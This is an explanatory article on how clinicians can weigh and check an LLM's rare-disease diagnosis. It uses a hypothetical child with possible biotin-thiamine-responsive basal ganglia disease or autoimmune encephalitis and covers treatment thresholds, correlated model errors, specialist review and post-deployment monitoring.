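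In biotin-thiamine-responsive basal ganglia disease, a faulty gene, *SLC19A3*, disrupts the transport of thiamine (vitamin B1) into cells. Without treatment, the disease can lead to permanent disability, coma and death. GeneReviews' *Biotin-Thiamine-Responsive Basal Ganglia Disease* recommends high doses of the vitamins biotin and thiamine as early as possible, and notes that symptoms typically resolve within days. *Biotin-thiamine responsive basal ganglia disease*, a review of cases in Kuwait, advises doctors to start the vitamins immediately, without waiting for the genetic result.

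The other is autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. Doctors treat it with steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system. *Autoimmune Encephalitis Misdiagnosis in Adults* (Flanagan, Geschwind and colleagues, 2022) describes 107 adults whom doctors had misdiagnosed with this disease. Of these, 84 received such treatment, and 17 of the 84 had recorded side effects, including psychosis, heart failure and bone death in the hip. The true number may be higher because the researchers relied on medical records.

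Nobody has measured *H* and *B* exactly for either treatment, so these values are only illustrative:

| | Vitamins | Immune-suppressing drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm if the patient doesn't have the disease (*H*)** | 0.1 | 10 |
| **Benefit if the patient has it (*B*)** | 50 | 40 |
| **Threshold** | 0.2% | 20% |
| **Benefit to 50 patients with the disease** | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| **Harm to 950 patients without it** | 95 | 9,500 |
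| **Net result for 1,000 patients** | +2,405 | −7,500 |

The last three rows show what would happen if doctors treated 1,000 children like Yusuf and the 5% estimate were correct. The vitamins would do a great deal of good, even though 95% of the children would not need them. The drugs would do far more harm than good. So a 5% chance justifies giving Yusuf the vitamins but not the drugs, at least for now.

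Living far from a hospital can raise the threshold for giving a dangerous drug. If Yusuf developed a severe infection while his immune system was suppressed, a city hospital might save him when his local one could not. If that doubled *H* from 10 to 20, the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. A patient without a specialist therefore sometimes needs stronger evidence before treatment than a patient in a city.

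Families also weigh harms and benefits differently. ICTworks describes a family in rural Kenya who must choose between expensive treatment for a grandmother and preventing malnutrition in a child. An LLM can calculate the threshold for acting, but it cannot decide for the family how much each use of the money matters.

The formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss recurrent blood clots, where a new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm, so the usual calculation counts it twice. They instead calculate how high the risk of a clot without treatment must be for treatment to be worthwhile, by dividing the drug's risk of serious harm by the proportion of clots it prevents. If a drug seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, treatment would be worthwhile above a risk of 2.5%. The same approach might suit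 some poorly characterised diseases, because a doctor could estimate a patient's risk of getting worse without first identifying the disease.

### When the sum goes wrong

The threshold is only useful if the probability is roughly right, although for the vitamin-responsive disease even a large overestimate would hardly matter. If the LLM's 5% should have been 0.1%, which is below the threshold, treating 1,000 such children would result in a net loss of about 50 points, or 0.05 per child.

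Overconfidence can do great harm when the drug is dangerous. One of the small models that Jiang and colleagues tested was right in only 4.3% of the rarer cases, although its average confidence was about 77%. A doctor who trusted that confidence would think the chance of a correct answer was well above the 20% threshold for giving the immune-suppressing drugs. If she treated 1,000 patients on this basis, the net result would be about −7,850 points.

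A different problem is that a harmless treatment can become harmful if it leads the doctor to miss a common disease. The *H* of 0.1 covers only the cost and inconvenience of the vitamins. But suppose that in 10% of the children who don't have the vitamin disease, the AI's suggestion leads the doctor to stop treating a brain infection, which harms each of them by 40 points. The average harm then rises from 0.1 to 4.1, and the threshold from 0.2% to 7.6%. At 5%, giving Yusuf the vitamins would no longer be worthwhile.

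The solution is to give the vitamins alongside the usual treatment. GeneReviews recommends antibacterial and antiviral drugs until doctors have ruled out an infection. A wrong diagnosis can hide other illnesses: of Flanagan and colleagues' 107 patients, ten had tumours, one had HIV-related brain disease and another had failing adrenal glands. One had Wernicke encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by too little thiamine, so the vitamin would have been the right treatment.

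### What a test can and cannot confirm

A confirmatory test is the best substitute for a specialist's check, because it can show that the AI is wrong even if nobody in the hospital understands the disease. For the vitamin-responsive disease, the test is sequencing *SLC19A3*, which a distant laboratory can do from a blood sample. According to GeneReviews, sequencing finds about 95% of the harmful variants, and a search for missing or duplicated pieces of the gene finds the rest. A variant of uncertain significance would neither confirm nor rule out the diagnosis.

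Other tests look more conclusive than they are. Doctors had read too much into a positive antibody test in many of the misdiagnosed patients in Flanagan and colleagues' study. Blood tests found antibodies against nerve tissue in 48 of 105 patients, while spinal fluid tests found them in only 7 of 91. Spinal fluid is therefore the better sample, but four patients whose spinal fluid contained an antibody strongly associated with autoimmune encephalitis still turned out to have other conditions, including a brain tumour.

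A generalist can also check a diagnosis against published criteria. For autoimmune encephalitis, these require memory loss, confusion or psychiatric symptoms that developed in less than three months, plus at least one sign such as new seizures, inflammation in the spinal fluid or a typical brain scan. Of the 107 misdiagnosed patients, 77 did not meet these basic requirements, so checking them would have raised doubts about most of the diagnoses at almost no cost. The check would have missed the other 30 misdiagnoses, including those of seven of the ten patients with tumours.

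### Asking a second AI system

LLMs tend to fail on the same patients, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. A second LLM is therefore a weaker check than an independent system would be. If two systems each missed the right disease in 30% of cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it in only 9%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 LLMs on a large set of general multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem of shared errors.

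Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found the same pattern in newer, general-purpose AI products. They gave seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 real medical cases that they had chosen to be difficult, mostly involving bone and joint images. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. At their average failure rate, about six such cases would be expected if the failures were independent and the cases equally hard. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer.

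Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLMs that judged other models' answers. By a standard formula, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), those ten models are equivalent to about 3.5 independent opinions. At the same correlation, the two systems that each miss 30% of cases would miss the same case about 13% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

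Combining models from different companies can help somewhat in diagnosing rare diseases. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, had three LLMs discuss 498 rare-disease cases while a fourth supervised. A team of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked the right disease first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Google's model alone, a difference of about nine patients. The gap was larger for the top ten suggestions, which included the right disease in 61.4% of cases for the mixed team and 56.4% for Google's model. Three copies of the Google model working together did slightly worse than one alone. In some of the mixed team's cases, two models agreed on the wrong disease and outvoted the one that was right.

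Agreement among an AI's answers is therefore weak protection against error. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed more than half the time on three standard tests, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in one experiment. Giving them retrieved evidence against their answers worked better, overturning 14–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

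Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the counter-evidence overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It would overturn 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. An overturned answer would have almost an even chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to seek more advice, but 120 wrong answers would not be overturned.

A phenotype matcher such as Exomiser is probably a better check on an LLM's answer than another LLM, because it works from disease profiles and fixed calculations, although it still depends on the same clinical notes. Disagreement between the LLM and the matcher is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one is wrong.

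The generalist and the AI may also catch some of each other's mistakes. Doctors make more errors when they are tired, for example, while an LLM's accuracy can change with the order of the facts it is given. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that LLMs may have learned doctors' bad habits from medical texts. The only way to find out whether doctors and a system make up for each other's mistakes is to test them on the same cases.

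### Asking specialists elsewhere

The European Union's 24 European Reference Networks began work in 2017. Each covers a group of rare or complex diseases and connects specialist hospitals in different countries. A patient's doctor can submit a file through a secure online system, and a panel of specialists discusses it and sends back advice, so the patient doesn't have to travel. A panel like this can restore a human check on an AI's answer, because its members can recognise an error.

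Flanagan and colleagues' study is good evidence that specialists catch mistakes, since doctors at six expert centres found the right explanation for all 107 patients. But the median time from first symptoms to the correct diagnosis was 16 months. The specialists also saw these patients in person, which a remote panel cannot do. The expert centres had made some of the misdiagnoses themselves.

The networks serve the EU and Norway, so a clinic elsewhere would need a similar arrangement. A panel that can review only one in ten of a hospital's AI-assisted diagnoses should prioritize those that would lead to a dangerous treatment or on which two systems disagree. Yusuf's doctor can give vitamins without a panel's permission, but she should try hard to get advice before suppressing his immune system.

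### Reviewing a sample later

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards, as Utah plans to do with AI prescriptions, takes much less time than reviewing all of them. It protects future patients, but it comes too late for those the system has already harmed. It also works poorly when there are few decisions. Suppose a group of clinics acts on 200 AI suggestions a year, five of which are dangerous mistakes, and specialists review a random 20. There is a 59% chance that the sample will contain none of the five.

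Random sampling is still useful for estimating how common ordinary mistakes are. To find dangerous ones, reviewers should look at every case in which a patient started a risky treatment, died or got worse, plus a small random sample of the rest. They also need information from after the decision, because if they see only the original notes, they may find the AI's wrong answer as convincing as the doctor did.

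### Seeing the patient again

A planned reassessment uses the patient's response to treatment as a test. It should work well for the vitamin-responsive disease, because symptoms typically resolve within days. If Yusuf has not improved after a week, the diagnosis becomes less likely but is not ruled out. GeneReviews notes that most babies who become ill in the first three months of life do badly even with the vitamins.

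Improvement after treatment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because symptoms can go away on their own. *An unusually mild case of biotin-thiamine-responsive basal ganglia disease* (2023) describes a 16-year-old whose first symptoms went away without any vitamins. If she had taken them that week, they would have seemed to work. Yusuf could recover from a viral infection while taking vitamins he doesn't need, and his parents might then give them to him for life.

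Steroids are even more misleading, because they can make people feel better whatever is wrong with them and can temporarily shrink some brain tumours. *Brain dysfunction and thyroid antibodies* reports on 12 patients who received a trial of immune treatment but turned out to have other conditions. Seven had reported improvement during earlier such trials, but none of the 12 improved on objective measures.

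The doctor should therefore decide before treatment what she will measure, when, and what result would make her stop. For Yusuf, she could film him walking and count his seizures each day. This doesn't require a specialist, but the family would have to return or the clinic would have to visit them.

### Why errors stay hidden

A clinic learns that a diagnosis was wrong only if somebody follows the patient, somebody reaches the right diagnosis, and the clinic is told. Suppose 100 patients start treatment on an AI's advice and 40 of them have the wrong diagnosis. If half of those 40 never return, and only a quarter of the rest see a specialist who corrects the mistake, the clinic will hear of five errors and think its error rate is 5% when it is 40%.

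Flanagan and colleagues could count only the patients who eventually reached a specialist clinic. At the four centres that reported both figures, 86 patients had been misdiagnosed with autoimmune encephalitis and 286 had the disease. Nobody knows how many people elsewhere are still taking drugs for a disease they don't have. If an AI misdiagnoses a patient in a remote town and the patient dies, the AI's diagnosis may go on the death certificate, and the hospital will then record the case as a correct diagnosis with a bad outcome.

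Rarity also hides patterns of error. If a system mistakes one disease for another half the time, four hospitals that each see one patient with that disease in a year will typically have two mistakes between them. The two hospitals affected see one mistake each, so neither has any reason to suspect the software. If all four pooled their cases, they would at least have reason to ask whether the software was at fault.

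A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without a clinic noticing, and the new model might score higher on average but be worse at recognising the one disease the clinic relied on it to recognise.

Good monitoring has to deal with each of these problems:

- **Record every case.** The clinic should log the AI's suggestion, its stated confidence, the model version and what the doctor did, including when she ignored it. Without this record, nobody can calculate an error rate.
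- **Contact every patient.** Somebody should phone or visit on fixed dates, such as one week, three months and a year after treatment begins. Patients who cannot be reached should count as unknown, not as successes.
- **Pool the results.** Hospitals should combine their cases by disease and by type of mistake, and specialist centres should report corrected diagnoses to the clinic that made them.
- **Retest every update.** A private collection of past cases can show what has changed. Sharma and colleagues keep 28 of their 32 cases secret so that future models cannot memorise the answers.

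Retesting could miss a small decline. If a system gets 60% of 300 stored cases right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Testers should also compare the two versions case by case and examine each case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. They should run each case several times, since an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

Someone must also be responsible for acting on the results. ICTworks wants the organisation that introduces a system to appoint a person to watch for errors, bias and declining performance. That person needs the power to switch the system off so that they can stop any harm they find.

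### Three decisions for Yusuf

Yusuf's doctor can order a test, start the vitamins or start the immune-suppressing drugs. Pauker and Kassirer added testing to their method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below one threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above a higher one. If it is in between, she should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

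Suppose an antibody test on spinal fluid detects 90% of children with autoimmune encephalitis and correctly clears 95% of those without it. Let *T*, the burden of the test, be 0.2 points. It is small because Yusuf needs a lumbar puncture anyway to look for infection. The lower threshold is:

((1 − specificity) × *H* + *T*) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × *H* + sensitivity × *B*) = 0.7 ÷ 36.5, or about 1.9%

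The upper threshold is:

(specificity × *H* − *T*) ÷ (specificity × *H* + (1 − sensitivity) × *B*) = 9.3 ÷ 13.5, or about 69%

If the probability of autoimmune encephalitis is 5%, as the LLM estimated, the test is clearly worthwhile. A positive result would raise the probability to about 49%, well above the 20% needed to justify treatment, and a negative result would lower it to about 0.6%. The next table compares the three decisions with doing nothing about the disease in question, and shows what happens if the LLM's estimate is wrong.

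| Average result per child | True probability 1% | True probability 5% | True probability 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test for autoimmune encephalitis, treat if positive** | −0.3 | +1.1 | +10.3 |
| **Start the vitamins now** | +0.4 | +2.4 | +14.9 |
| **Start the immune-suppressing drugs now** | −9.5 | −7.5 | +5.0 |

The vitamins are worthwhile in every column. Even at 30%, testing for autoimmune encephalitis first is better than starting the drugs immediately, unless waiting for the result would eliminate nearly half of the treatment's benefit. That could happen if Yusuf were deteriorating quickly and the result would take weeks. The doctor would then have a much harder decision and an urgent reason to call a specialist.

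By this calculation, giving the vitamins before the genetic result arrives is better than waiting. If each child has a 5% chance of having the disease, waiting could avoid at most 0.095 points of harm per child by sparing healthy children the vitamins. Immediate treatment gives an average benefit of 2.5 points per child before subtracting harms, so waiting would be worse than treating everyone if the delay lost 4% of that benefit.

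The doctor should first check for signs of raised pressure in Yusuf's skull, which can make a lumbar puncture dangerous. If the risk raised *T* from 0.2 to 2, the testing threshold would rise to 6.8%, so a 5% suspicion of autoimmune encephalitis would no longer justify the procedure. She should treat him for infection in either case, take blood for the genetic test and start the vitamins the same day. If he needs seizure medicine, she should avoid sodium valproate, which GeneReviews advises against in the vitamin-responsive disease.

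She should hold back the immune-suppressing drugs until she has the antibody result and, if at all possible, a specialist's opinion. If the laboratory sequences *SLC19A3* and finds nothing, it should also look for missing pieces of the gene before she stops the vitamins.
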